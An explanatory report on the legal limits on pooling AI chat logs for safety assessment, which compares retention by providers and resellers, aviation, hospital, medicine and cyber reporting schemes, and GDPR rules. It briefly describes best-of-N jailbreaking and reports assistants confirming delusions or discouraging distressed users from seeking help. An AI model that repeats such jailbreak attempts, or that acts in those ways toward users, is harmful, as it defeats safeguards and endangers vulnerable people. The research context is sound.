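# Data protection and confidentiality limits on pooling AI usage data for safety assessment

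## What pooled usage data could show, and who holds the pieces

AI usage data are the prompts people write to an AI model, the outputs it returns, and related data that a company records or derives, such as timestamps, account identifiers and scores from automated classifiers that look for misuse. Pooling means combining these data, or results computed from them, across several products or customers. Safety researchers want to pool data because some harms are too rare or too scattered to notice within a single product. Data protection law, confidentiality contracts and trade secrecy limit who may pool data, and many of the relevant rules predate modern chatbots.

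### From one model to many products

A provider is a company that develops a model and offers it to others. OpenAI, which runs the ChatGPT app, and Anthropic, which runs the Claude app, are providers. Both also sell access through an API, an interface that lets another company's software send prompts and receive outputs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google resell many of the same models through their cloud services. Deployers are organisations that build a model into their own product or work, and they may buy access from the provider or a reseller. Someone using a debt adviser's chat window will often not know which model produces the replies or whose servers their messages pass through.

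Who holds the records depends on how people reach the model. When they use the provider's own app, the provider has the whole conversation and the user's account, for periods that Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists for Claude. When they use a deployer's product built on the API, the provider still receives the text, but the account is the deployer's. The provider can tell that a debt-advice company sent a prompt, but not which client wrote it unless the company passes that on. OpenAI stores API prompts, responses and classifier outputs in what it calls abuse monitoring logs. Anthropic's rule is less clear. Its *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a 30-day limit for keeping API inputs and outputs. According to its newer *API and data retention*, the company keeps no conversation content by default, except for a group of its most capable models, which it calls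 Covered Models and for which it requires 30-day retention.

Resellers usually don't share the text of prompts and outputs with the model's provider. According to AWS's *Data retention*, any prompts and outputs that Bedrock, Amazon's model service, retains stay with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and the provider does not receive them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists what AWS keeps for particular models. Microsoft likewise tells customers that OpenAI has no access to their prompts, but Anthropic itself processes the data when customers use Claude through the same Microsoft service. Public accounts conflict about Claude's top models on Google's cloud. In August 2026, Google told customers that they had to enable sharing with Anthropic, but according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the retained data stay in Google's cloud.

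| Route | Who stores the text | What that party keeps, and for how long | Does the model's provider receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer apps | Anthropic | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; flagged chats up to 2 years, their classifier scores up to 7 | Yes |
| OpenAI's API | OpenAI | Prompts, responses and classifier outputs, up to 30 days by default | Yes |
| Covered Models on Anthropic's API | Anthropic | All prompts and outputs for 30 days; flagged ones up to 2 years | Yes |
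| Most OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS | Traffic that a classifier flags, up to 30 days | No |
| Claude Fable models on Bedrock | AWS | All traffic, up to 30 days | No |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft | Samples that show signs of abuse, for human review | No |
| Claude Fable and Mythos on Google's cloud | Google | All traffic, up to 30 days | Accounts conflict |
| Any route, at the deployer's end | The deployer | Its client accounts, and whatever else it chooses to log | Only if the deployer shares it |

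Some business customers have also negotiated zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after answering.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides post-release data about a model into data on where companies have integrated it, how people use the resulting applications, and what harm follows. It describes the collection of all three as largely voluntary, fragmented and poorly standardised. The routes above suggest one reason, which is that no single party holds all the data. A provider or reseller sees traffic and a debt-advice firm knows its clients, but the outcome that matters most, a client who never rings a helpline, may leave no record with anybody.

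### Harm that shows only in the aggregate

Aggregate harm is harm that becomes visible or serious only across many interactions or deployments. It covers both coordinated misuse and small harms to ordinary users that add up.

In coordinated misuse, someone spreads an attack over many prompts, sessions or accounts so that no single piece looks alarming. Best-of-N jailbreaking is a simple case, in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden request and waits for one to get through. Anthropic cites this, along with espionage and extortion campaigns, to explain why it wants to look across requests, though it argues from the nature of the attacks and offers no case data. To find coordinated misuse, an analyst must be able to link records by account, phrasing or target.

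Even without an attacker, a model that treats ordinary users badly only once in many thousands of conversations can do so many times in total if it is widely used. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured one such harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. A weaker model first discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest on a scale from none to severe. The most common severe problem was what they call reality distortion potential, where the assistant, for example, confirms a delusion or supplies invented information. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases a day.

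The 0.076% figure covers conversations that could distort someone's beliefs. Signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief, appeared in 0.048% of conversations. The researchers regard this as a lower bound because people seldom come back to report what happened. The grading is also imprecise. The stronger model came within one level of the human grade more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, and a figure as small as 0.076% could change considerably under a stricter one.

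Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so a company that waited for complaints would probably miss the problem. The same limit applies to the proposal in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) that members of the public submit reports and an evaluator combine them to assess the model. Because people volunteer these reports, they avoid much of the difficulty over logs, but they can only contain what people notice and object to. Privacy restrictions also confined Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts. They argue that the harm compounds over repeated conversations, but they could not follow a person from one chat to the next, even though one company held all the text.

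Most of the evidence providers have offered for keeping business customers' text concerns coordinated misuse, and it does not automatically apply to assessing other harms. Logs used to catch an extortion gang must contain identifiers and remain linkable, but an assessor may need little more than counts to find out whether a model is slightly bad for people in debt.

### A hypothetical: 400 deployers and a debt-advice chatbot

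Suppose that 400 deployers use the same model and that each has 50,000 conversations a month, 20 million in all. One of the 400 runs a debt-advice chatbot. Distressed people turn up in all of these products, and in 2 of every 100,000 conversations the model discourages such a person from seeking help, perhaps by telling someone close to despair that a counsellor would not understand. The provider then ships an update and the rate doubles, to 4 per 100,000. (The case is hypothetical, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.)

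At the debt-advice firm, the expected monthly count goes from 1 to 2, which is too small a change for the firm to reasonably conclude anything from its own logs. Rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution. With an expected count of 1, the chance of seeing no cases is 1/e, or about 37%, the chance of seeing exactly one is the same, and the chance of seeing two or more is about 26%. At the old rate, the firm would see two or more cases by chance in roughly one month out of four, and about 106 of the 400 deployers would do so in any normal month. After the update, 41% of the deployers would still see one case or none.

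Across all 400 deployers, the expected count rises from 400 to 800. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, here 20, so the increase is about 20 standard deviations, too large to attribute to chance.

Detecting a doubling takes far fewer than 400 deployers, though. If each expects one case a month, a doubling across *k* deployers is a rise of √*k* standard deviations, which is three for nine deployers and five for 25. The debt-advice firm could detect it alone, since nine months of its own records would be as useful as one month from nine firms, but it would have to keep records for that long and the harm would continue in the meantime. Large pools are most useful for detecting smaller changes. Even with all 400 deployers included, a 10% rise, from 400 cases to 440, is only two standard deviations.

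The assumptions behind these figures would be hard to meet with real logs. All 400 deployers would have to define "distressed" and "discourages" the same way, which in practice means running the same classifier at the same settings. A classifier that wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 10,000 would add 2,000 false cases a month to the 400 real ones. The doubling of real cases would still be detectable, at about eight standard deviations, if the error rate stayed constant. But if the error rate rose from 10 to 12 per 100,000, the extra 400 false cases would look exactly like the effect of the update. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which presents a method for comparing AI harms between two periods, also relies on measuring the same way in both periods so that stable biases cancel out.

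Events must also be independent. If cases arrive in groups of ten because one user keeps returning with the same crisis, the standard deviation rises from 20 to about 63, and the jump shrinks to about six standard deviations. The pool must also count each case only once. The firm, its reseller and the provider may each hold a copy of the same conversation, so if resellers join the pool in the month of the update, the total can double with no change in the model.

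The pool needs to include each deployer's number of conversations as well as its number of cases. If cases doubled to 800 but use also doubled, the rate would be the same as before. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports that total harm from conversational AI is rising, but that use is apparently rising faster, so harm per use is falling.

Pooling can also hide a problem. If the update affected only 20 deployers that serve people in financial trouble, the overall count would rise from 400 to 420, or one standard deviation. The count for those 20 alone would rise from 20 to 40, or about four and a half standard deviations. To count them separately, the assessor has to know what each deployer does, and labelling the data with that information makes it easier to work out whose clients the figures describe.

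Very little of this requires gathering the conversations in one place. Four hundred pairs of numbers would show the jump. To produce those numbers, someone has to run the classifier over the text, wherever it is stored, and someone would have to read some of the conversations to find out what the update broke.

A provider can test the model before release and watch its own app without any customer data, but both methods can miss the change. Testing helps, but Ziosi and colleagues find that evaluations still predict real-world behaviour poorly and that many harms emerge only once companies have built a model into their applications. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* cites an update to a model's "personality" that OpenAI failed to recognise as a problem beforehand. The provider could see the fault in its own app if it occurred there, but not if it depended on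 the instructions that deployers give the model or on the sort of people they serve.

### The legal terms

Much of the relevant law is European. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, governs what organisations do with personal data, including storing them. *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025) explains that personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable human being, which excludes information about companies. Even without a name, a prompt that mentions a job, a small town and the size of a debt may be enough to single somebody out. Pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name and someone keeps the key separately, are still personal data. Data about people fall outside the regulation only if they are anonymous, meaning that nobody can identify a person from them by means they are reasonably likely to use.

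The GDPR divides responsibility between controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data and bear most of the duties, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf and under its instructions. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025) gives guidance to EU institutions, which are covered by a parallel regulation. In one of its examples, an institution builds a recruitment tool on a model bought from a supplier, and a second institution enters its applicants' details into the tool. The second institution is the controller for that use because it supplies the details and chooses the purpose. By the same reasoning, the debt-advice firm is the controller of its clients' conversations, and a provider that only answers the firm's prompts is a processor.

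The EDPS warns that "provider" and "deployer" do not correspond to "controller" and "processor", and a contract alone cannot settle which role a company has, because that depends on who actually makes the decisions. *AI Meets the GDPR* counts the retention period and the choice of recipients among the controller's decisions. Anthropic describes itself as the processor for its API, yet it also sets the 30-day retention period for Covered Models. A provider that sets a retention period for its own safety purpose looks at least partly like a controller.

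A confidentiality contract requires whoever signs it to keep the other side's information private and use it only for agreed purposes. It can cover material that contains no personal data, such as source code or a merger plan, so removing names does not satisfy the duty. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A deployer's prompts or a provider's classifiers can qualify, but an owner who shares them without safeguards risks losing the protection.

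A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A safety case for the model in the hypothetical might claim that the model discourages distressed users from seeking help in fewer than 3 of every 100,000 conversations. A month of one deployer's logs could not support or refute that claim.

Any pooling scheme has to settle whether anyone may keep the conversations after the model has answered, whether whoever keeps them may reuse them, and whether anyone may combine them with other deployers' records. The debt-advice chatbot raises all three questions. If the firm's contract forbids keeping the conversations, there will be nothing to count later. Reuse is a separate question because the clients typed in order to get help with their debts, and the GDPR tests whether a new use, such as measuring the model's safety, is compatible with the purpose for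 which the firm collected the data. Permission to keep and read one customer's text also does not include permission to combine it with the records of the other 399 deployers. Microsoft, for example, already stores some prompts for human review, but separates them by customer and region.

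## How aviation, medicine and cybersecurity got legal permission to pool safety data

Other industries faced the same questions about keeping, reusing and combining records long before chatbots existed. In response, US and EU lawmakers and regulators wrote special rules for safety data. Four of the resulting schemes are old enough to have a track record. They cover aviation incidents, mistakes in US hospitals, side effects of medicines in the EU, and signs of cyberattacks in the US.

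### Aviation, from 1976

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a hill. The pilots told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines (NASA, 2021). That December, TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines US pilots, opened a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from reporting. It asked NASA, which has no power over licences, to collect the reports instead. NASA has done so through the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976.

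Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else may report a hazard or a mistake to NASA. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. They merge reports of the same event into one record to avoid double counting, which would also be a problem in a pool of AI usage data. They may also phone the reporter for details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt, removes everything that identifies anyone, and destroys the original. The records that analysts choose for full analysis go into a publicly searchable database.

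FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes two protections. The first is a binding regulation that bars the FAA from using a report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents with the names still attached. The second protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation from another source. A pilot can then avoid a fine or suspension by showing NASA's receipt for a report filed within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and followed five years without another violation.

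None of this relaxes privacy duties much, because reporters mostly describe their own work. Fear of punishment had kept people from reporting, and the FAA reduced that fear enough for them to start. By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports, including 106,087 that year, and had sent 7,436 safety alerts to organisations able to act on them, about one for every 280 reports.

Some alerts concern faults that one company could easily have missed. In 2023, for example, reports led the FAA to discover that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for a holding pattern. Each group could have followed its own chart correctly without noticing the problem. NASA chose the examples in its briefing, and they don't establish how many accidents the alerts prevented, but they show that outside authorities confirmed and corrected specific hazards.

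The reports are much less useful for measuring how common a hazard is. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an aviation reference article, warns against treating them as a statistically valid sample. For example, NASA's figures show that reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet, so the drop isn't evidence that each flight became safer.

The EU's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, controllers, engineers and other aviation staff to report events that may pose a significant safety risk, normally within 72 hours, and lets them report others voluntarily. National authorities leave personal details out of their databases. They pass the records to a European Central Repository within 30 days, according to *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?*, guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA). Safety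 regulators and accident investigators across the EU have full access to the repository.

SKYbrary's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* reproduces the regulation's sole stated objective, which is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to assign blame or liability. The regulation protects staff who report honest mistakes from action by their employers and, to a large extent, by the state, though national criminal law still applies. It does not protect wilful misconduct or grossly ignoring an obvious risk, and *European Union Regulations* quotes these exceptions in full. European staff therefore must report and have some protection when they do, whereas American pilots have the protection but no duty to report.

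### US hospitals, from 2005

Hospitals were reluctant to write down analyses of their own mistakes, let alone compare them with other hospitals, because a patient's lawyer could seek them as evidence. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005.

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals, doctors and other care providers send information about errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, an outside body approved by the US health department. Material they prepare for these reports becomes "patient safety work product", which is confidential and privileged. Litigants generally can't subpoena it or use it as evidence, and disciplinary boards can't use it against a doctor. One narrow exception allows evidence of a crime into a criminal trial, but only after a judge has examined it in private. A hospital may not punish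 an employee for reporting in good faith. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses the material faces a fine.

Medical privacy rules could have blocked this sharing, since error reports usually include facts about a patient. Congress solved this by classifying the work as part of a hospital's "health care operations", for which US privacy rules already allowed hospitals to use patient data without asking each patient. The safety organisation can therefore receive identifiable records, but the identities of patients and providers must be removed before the data enter a national network of databases for wider analysis.

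The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still prove what happened. Courts have spent years deciding what else falls outside the privilege, mainly because many states also require hospitals to prepare incident reports for regulators. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the federal act to withhold a report that state rules required it to create. Florida's constitution gives patients access to records of adverse medical incidents, and the state's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017). Hospitals now have to consider why they are creating a document and where to store it before they know whether a court will see it.

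Participation is voluntary, and the health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that only 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. The national databases published their first results that year, 14 years after the act. Nearly all the participating hospitals told the inspector general that they found the arrangement valuable, but this is weaker evidence than NASA has, because it relies on participants' opinions rather than specific hazards that others confirmed.

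### Medicines in the EU

The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, has run a database of suspected side effects called EudraVigilance since 2001. The law governing it comes mainly from reforms that took effect in 2012. A company that sells a medicine must record every suspected side effect it learns of. It must send serious cases to the database within 15 days and non-serious cases from within the EU within 90 days. Patients and doctors can also report directly to national authorities, and some member states require doctors to do so.

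The GDPR gives health data the strict protection it reserves for special category data, but it allows organisations to process them where a law requires it for the safety of medicines and provides suitable safeguards. Companies therefore don't need the patient's consent to report a case. They identify the patient by details such as initials, age and sex, or by a code, so the reports are pseudonymised rather than anonymous. Regulators see the full case data. Companies have more limited access, which includes cases that others reported involving their active substances. The public sees summary figures.

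Unlike the US hospital act, the scheme has no general rule keeping its contents out of court. Reporting is largely compulsory, and companies that fail to report risk a penalty. The scheme typically collects far more than a million reports a year.

The best-known recent example of the database's value is the detection of a rare clotting disorder after AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. By 22 March 2021, when around 25 million people in Europe had received the vaccine, the database held 62 cases of clots in veins of the brain and 24 in veins of the abdomen, or about one reported case per 290,000 people. At that rate, a country that had vaccinated half a million people would have expected about two cases, too few to say much about cause. Doctors in several countries had also noticed that the clots came with low platelet counts. This unusual combination made the pattern much easier to recognise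 than a slight rise in a common illness would have been.

Requiring drug companies to report side effects does not solve under-reporting, because they can report only the ones they hear about. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of reported side effects with the number researchers found by other means. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported. A database of such reports can still reveal a striking new harm, but its counts are a poor guide to how often the harm occurs.

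### Cyberattacks, from 2015

Before 2015, US companies had no readily available way to share information about cyber threats with the government, according to *Cybersecurity* (2025), a briefing from GAO, Congress's audit office. They also worried about lawsuits, and competitors who exchange information have to consider antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addressed these concerns with two permissions, set out in the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2018).

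The first permission allows a private company to monitor its own computer systems for cybersecurity purposes, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Monitoring includes scanning and possessing any information that the systems store, process or transmit. With written consent, the company may also monitor another organisation's systems. The second allows companies to share cyber threat indicators with each other and with the government. An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify a threat, such as a method of defeating a security control or the address of a malicious website.

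Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows to be personal and that is not directly related to the threat, or use software designed to remove it. An attacker's email address can stay in because it relates to the threat, and so can a bystander's details if the company does not recognise them as personal.

Companies can submit indicators through the Department of Homeland Security's automated system, which passes them to seven federal departments and offices, including the Department of Justice. Agencies may use the indicators for cybersecurity and to respond to listed dangers and crimes, including fraud, espionage, child exploitation and specific threats of death, but not to regulate a company's lawful activities. Sharing is voluntary. A company that follows the rules is immune from lawsuits over the sharing, keeps its trade secret protection and has an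 antitrust exemption.

The volume is large and erratic. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), from the department's inspector general, gives figures for the automated system:

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participating organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
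| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The number of participants fell from 304 to 150 in 2021 and kept falling until 2023. The number of indicators depends mostly on one or two large contributors. It fell sharply in 2022, when a federal body that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 because one private security platform joined and supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants.

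These counts don't measure how many attacks were stopped. GAO concluded that the act had contributed positively to sharing. Participants told the inspector general that the system was useful, but only 10 of the 135 organisations contacted gave feedback. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that a review by inspectors general found that, despite the immunity, legal and competitive concerns still discouraged companies from sharing.

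According to the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), the agencies received no notices in 2023 or 2024 that anyone had failed to remove unrelated personal information, and knew of no harm to privacy. This is mildly reassuring, though people whose details were left in would rarely find out and complain.

Congress passed the act for ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). After a second lapse of a few days, the president signed a renewal on 3 February that ran to 30 September 2026 and, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), also covered the period since the first lapse. A further stopgap keeps the protections in place only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities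 and other industries want an extension to 2035, but Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has refused to allow one without a provision on free speech.

The lapses offer a rough test of how much the legal protection matters. In *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026), Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat data, said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, although the uncertainty might have deterred newcomers. Established members may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the act, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a permanent repeal would do. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warns that private exchange of threat information might collapse without the act.

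### The parts of a statutory safety exception

A statutory safety exception is a law that permits or requires people to share data for safety despite privacy or confidentiality duties. The four schemes suggest six parts that such a law can have:

| Part | US aviation | US hospitals | EU medicines | US cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined safety purpose | Finding hazards in the airspace system | Improving patient safety and care | Detecting harm from medicines | Protecting information systems |
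| Permission or duty to share | Anyone may | Care providers may | Companies must | Companies may |
| Trusted recipient | NASA | Approved safety organisation | European Medicines Agency | Other companies or Homeland Security |
| De-identification | Names deleted, originals destroyed | Identities removed before national pooling | Codes or partial details replace names | Known, unrelated personal details removed |
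| Bar on other uses | No FAA enforcement, except for crimes and accidents | Privileged in court and discipline, with narrow exceptions | No general bar | No regulation of lawful activity; listed crimes allowed |
| Protection for the reporter | Waiver of some penalties | No retaliation by employers | Little for companies, which face penalties for silence | Immunity from lawsuits and antitrust claims |

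Of the parts that make up these legal schemes, only the defined purpose takes much the same form in all three fields. The other parts can partly substitute for each other. The EU's medicines law can work with little protection for companies because it requires them to report, while a voluntary scheme has to protect reporters or they won't take part. An independent recipient matters most where reporters fear the regulator, which is why the FAA turned to NASA to collect reports. Security companies mostly want to warn each other, so Congress was able to let them share information directly.

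De-identification also limits what assessors can learn. Once NASA has destroyed an original report, nobody can go back to ask a question the analysts did not think of. EudraVigilance keeps coded case records, so regulators can follow up a case and look for duplicates, but the data remain subject to the GDPR.

### Event reports and ordinary conversations

Most of these schemes depend on someone noticing that something has gone wrong, such as a pilot who realises the plane is at the wrong altitude or a doctor who sees a clot. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents does too. But often no one notices aggregate harm from AI. A client whom the debt-advice chatbot discourages from ringing a helpline may leave satisfied, and Sharma and colleagues found that users rated potentially harmful conversations higher than average.

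Finding those cases requires searching conversations that look ordinary. Even after the update in the hypothetical, the chatbot's fault appears in 4 of every 100,000 conversations, so a classifier would have to process an average of 25,000 conversations to find each real case. The loss of privacy falls mainly on the people in the other 24,999. The clients also wrote to get help with their debts and made no decision about safety research, unlike a pilot, who decides what to put in a report.

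An assessor who searches every conversation also learns the total number, and can therefore calculate a rate. NASA can't calculate one from its reports, however many it receives.

The older schemes include some precedents for searching ordinary records. The 2015 cybersecurity act permits companies to scan all the traffic on their systems and share only the indicators they find. Under European guidance, drug companies should check the websites and social media pages they control for mentions of side effects. Many airlines use flight data monitoring, in which software checks recordings of routine flights for signs such as an unusually steep approach. In all three cases, the organization that already holds the records searches them and does not pass on most of the material.

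These precedents work best when analysts can specify in advance what to look for. They can flag a steep aircraft approach using a numerical threshold and identify a malicious internet address by checking it against a list. But deciding whether a chatbot "discouraged" someone from seeking help requires judgement.

The cybersecurity act also covers only threats to the security of information systems. It might cover a gang that uses a model to break into companies. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, though he wants Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers. The act doesn't permit anyone to search for a model's bad advice to a person in debt, because that advice is not an attack on a computer system.

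## Purpose limitation and legal bases under the GDPR, from 2018

The EU AI Act imposes some monitoring duties, but whether a company may reuse a chatbot conversation to study safety still depends largely on the GDPR's general rules. These rules cover which company is responsible for the new use, whether that use fits the original purpose of collection, and which legal basis applies. Health details and other special category data need a further exception, and reuse that complies with some of these rules may still breach others.

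Suppose a client of the debt-advice firm writes that she owes €9,000, her antidepressants have stopped working and her husband gambles. She asks whether to ring a counselling line. The model replies that a counsellor would not understand money problems and offers to draw up a budget instead. An assessor would want to count rare cases like this.

### Who is responsible for the log

The firm is the controller of this conversation and the provider is its processor. The provider can do some safety work in that role. For example, if the firm tells the provider to run a classifier over the firm's logs and report the results, the provider is still acting for the firm.

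The position changes when the provider decides for itself to study the log, for example to compare all 400 deployers. Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides the purposes and means of some processing counts as the controller for it. The provider then has a controller's duties, but this does not permit it to carry out the study. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, states in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) that a processor that goes beyond its instructions in this way infringes the GDPR and may face corrective measures or liability.

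The lawful route is for the firm to agree to pass the data on for the provider's own purpose. The firm must then justify the disclosure, and the provider must justify its use of the data. The client can then also ask the provider to erase her data, although the provider may know her only by a code. If the provider and the deployers designed the study together, they could be joint controllers and would have to agree who handles which duties. Under the draft guidelines, even a company that helps design a study but never sees the data can be a joint controller.

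If the client had used ChatGPT directly, no processor would have had to become a controller. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) names OpenAI Ireland as the controller for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The policy does not cover content that OpenAI processes for business customers, such as API users. For its own app, OpenAI can tell users before they type anything that it will also use their conversations for safety. The EDPB accepts that a company can collect data for several purposes, including research, and a purpose stated at the outset doesn't have to pass a compatibility test.

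The debt-advice firm could do much the same by telling new clients that it will also use their conversations to measure the chatbot's safety. That would settle the question of purpose for future conversations, but not for the logs it already holds, and the firm would still need a legal basis.

### The five compatibility factors

Article 5(1)(b) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing that is incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists the factors a controller must consider before using data for a new purpose, unless the person has consented to the new use or a law provides for it. These are the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection and the relationship with the people concerned, the nature of the data, the consequences for those people, and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

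The list is not exhaustive, and the regulation doesn't say how much weight each factor carries. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), its main guidance on AI models, says the test may be relevant to them but does not analyse it. For the client's conversation, the factors would probably apply as follows:

| Factor | Blocking abuse of the service | Measuring harm across all deployers | Giving the logs to outside researchers |
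|---|---|---|---|
| Link to debt advice | Close, since abuse can disrupt the service | Fairly close, since the study tests the advice itself | Depends on the study |
| Context and relationship | Many clients would expect some security checks | Few would expect the model's developer to compare 400 products | Very few would expect strangers to read their chats |
| Nature of the data | Debts, health, sometimes suspected crimes | Debts and health, plus a new label such as "distressed" | The full text, including details about relatives |
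| Consequences for the client | Serious if a false alarm closes her account | Slight if the results are only totals | Serious if someone recognises her or the logs leak |
| Possible safeguards | Short retention, a human check before any action | Counting at each firm, no decisions about individuals | Coded records, remote access, ethical review |

Abuse monitoring is the new use most closely linked to the original service, but it has some of the worst consequences for users. A classifier could wrongly flag a client as an extortionist for pasting in a loan shark's threatening letter to ask what it means. The monitoring is probably compatible with the original purpose if a person checks each flag before the company acts and the company quickly deletes unflagged conversations.

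Measuring harm puts the client at little direct risk, and she has an interest in advice that doesn't hurt her. The difficulty is her relationship with the organisations involved, because she knows the firm but may never have heard of the provider and has no connection with the other 399 deployers. This matters much less if the firm runs the classifier itself and sends the provider only two totals, because the provider then never receives her words for the study.

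For outside researchers, the result under the five factors depends almost entirely on their research question. A study of whether chatbots discourage people in distress from seeking help is obviously linked to the client's conversation, unlike a study of household spending. Under these factors alone, handing over the full text would be the hardest of the three uses to defend.

### The special rule for research and statistics

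Researchers may not need to pass that test, because under Article 5(1)(b) further processing for scientific research or statistics is not incompatible with the original purpose if it follows the safeguards in Article 89. The outside researchers, who do badly in the table, therefore have a route that the provider's abuse team lacks.

The EDPB proposes six signs of genuine research:

- a methodical approach, such as a research plan
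- ethical standards
- results that others can check
- independent, qualified researchers
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to contribute something new to science

Work that shows all six can be presumed to be research. If any are missing, the controller has to explain why the work still qualifies. Companies can qualify, and the draft gives the example of a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university, submits to ethical review and publishes a paper. A retailer that analyses its customers' purchases for its own marketing does not qualify.

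The provider's study would be close to the start-up's project if it were a planned comparison of the months before and after an update, with published results. It would be closer to the retailer's analysis if it were a dashboard that product managers checked every week, even though the provider's aim is more worthwhile than the retailer's. The draft allows researchers to withhold trade secrets, but a provider that published only favourable results would struggle to show independence.

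The GDPR's rule for statistics may fit better. Under Recital 162, the result of statistical work is aggregate data, and neither that result nor the underlying personal data may be used to support decisions about a particular person. A finding that the model discourages 4 distressed people per 100,000 conversations meets that description. A provider relying on this rule has to keep counting separate from enforcement, because a search that also leads to account bans supports decisions about particular people.

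Article 89 requires researchers and statisticians to use no more personal data than they need. They must use anonymous data if that is enough for the purpose, and otherwise pseudonymised data where possible. The draft permits data that directly identify people only where strictly necessary and proportionate. It also suggests independent oversight, confidentiality agreements and secure environments. In one example, schools send coded pupil records, including teachers' notes on behaviour and wellbeing, to a public agency. Approved researchers work on the records remotely and can download only aggregated results. Chat logs could be handled in much the same way, though removing the client's name would still leave details of her debts, medication and marriage in the text.

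The GDPR also permits longer storage for research, but only for data that the organisation will use solely for research, statistics or public archives. The EDPB would not accept storage for unspecified future research. A company would have to name at least an area of research, show that the future projects are reasonably foreseeable and regularly review whether it still needs the data. This protects clients from indefinite storage, but if someone discovers an unexpected fault a year later, assessors may no longer have the logs that could show when it began.

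These guidelines are a consultation draft, and the final text may differ. Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 25 June 2026. The EDPB's factsheet from the same month, *Scientific research* (2026), keeps the two main conditions, that the work is genuinely scientific and that it has appropriate safeguards.

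### Whether safety monitoring is compatible

The best argument that safety monitoring is compatible with the original purpose is that it serves the same end. The client typed to get advice that would help her, and monitoring checks whether that advice harms people like her. Selling her details to a lender would not serve that end. The check produces totals and leads to no decision about her. Pooling data across firms would also reveal a rise in the harm sooner than one firm's own logs could.

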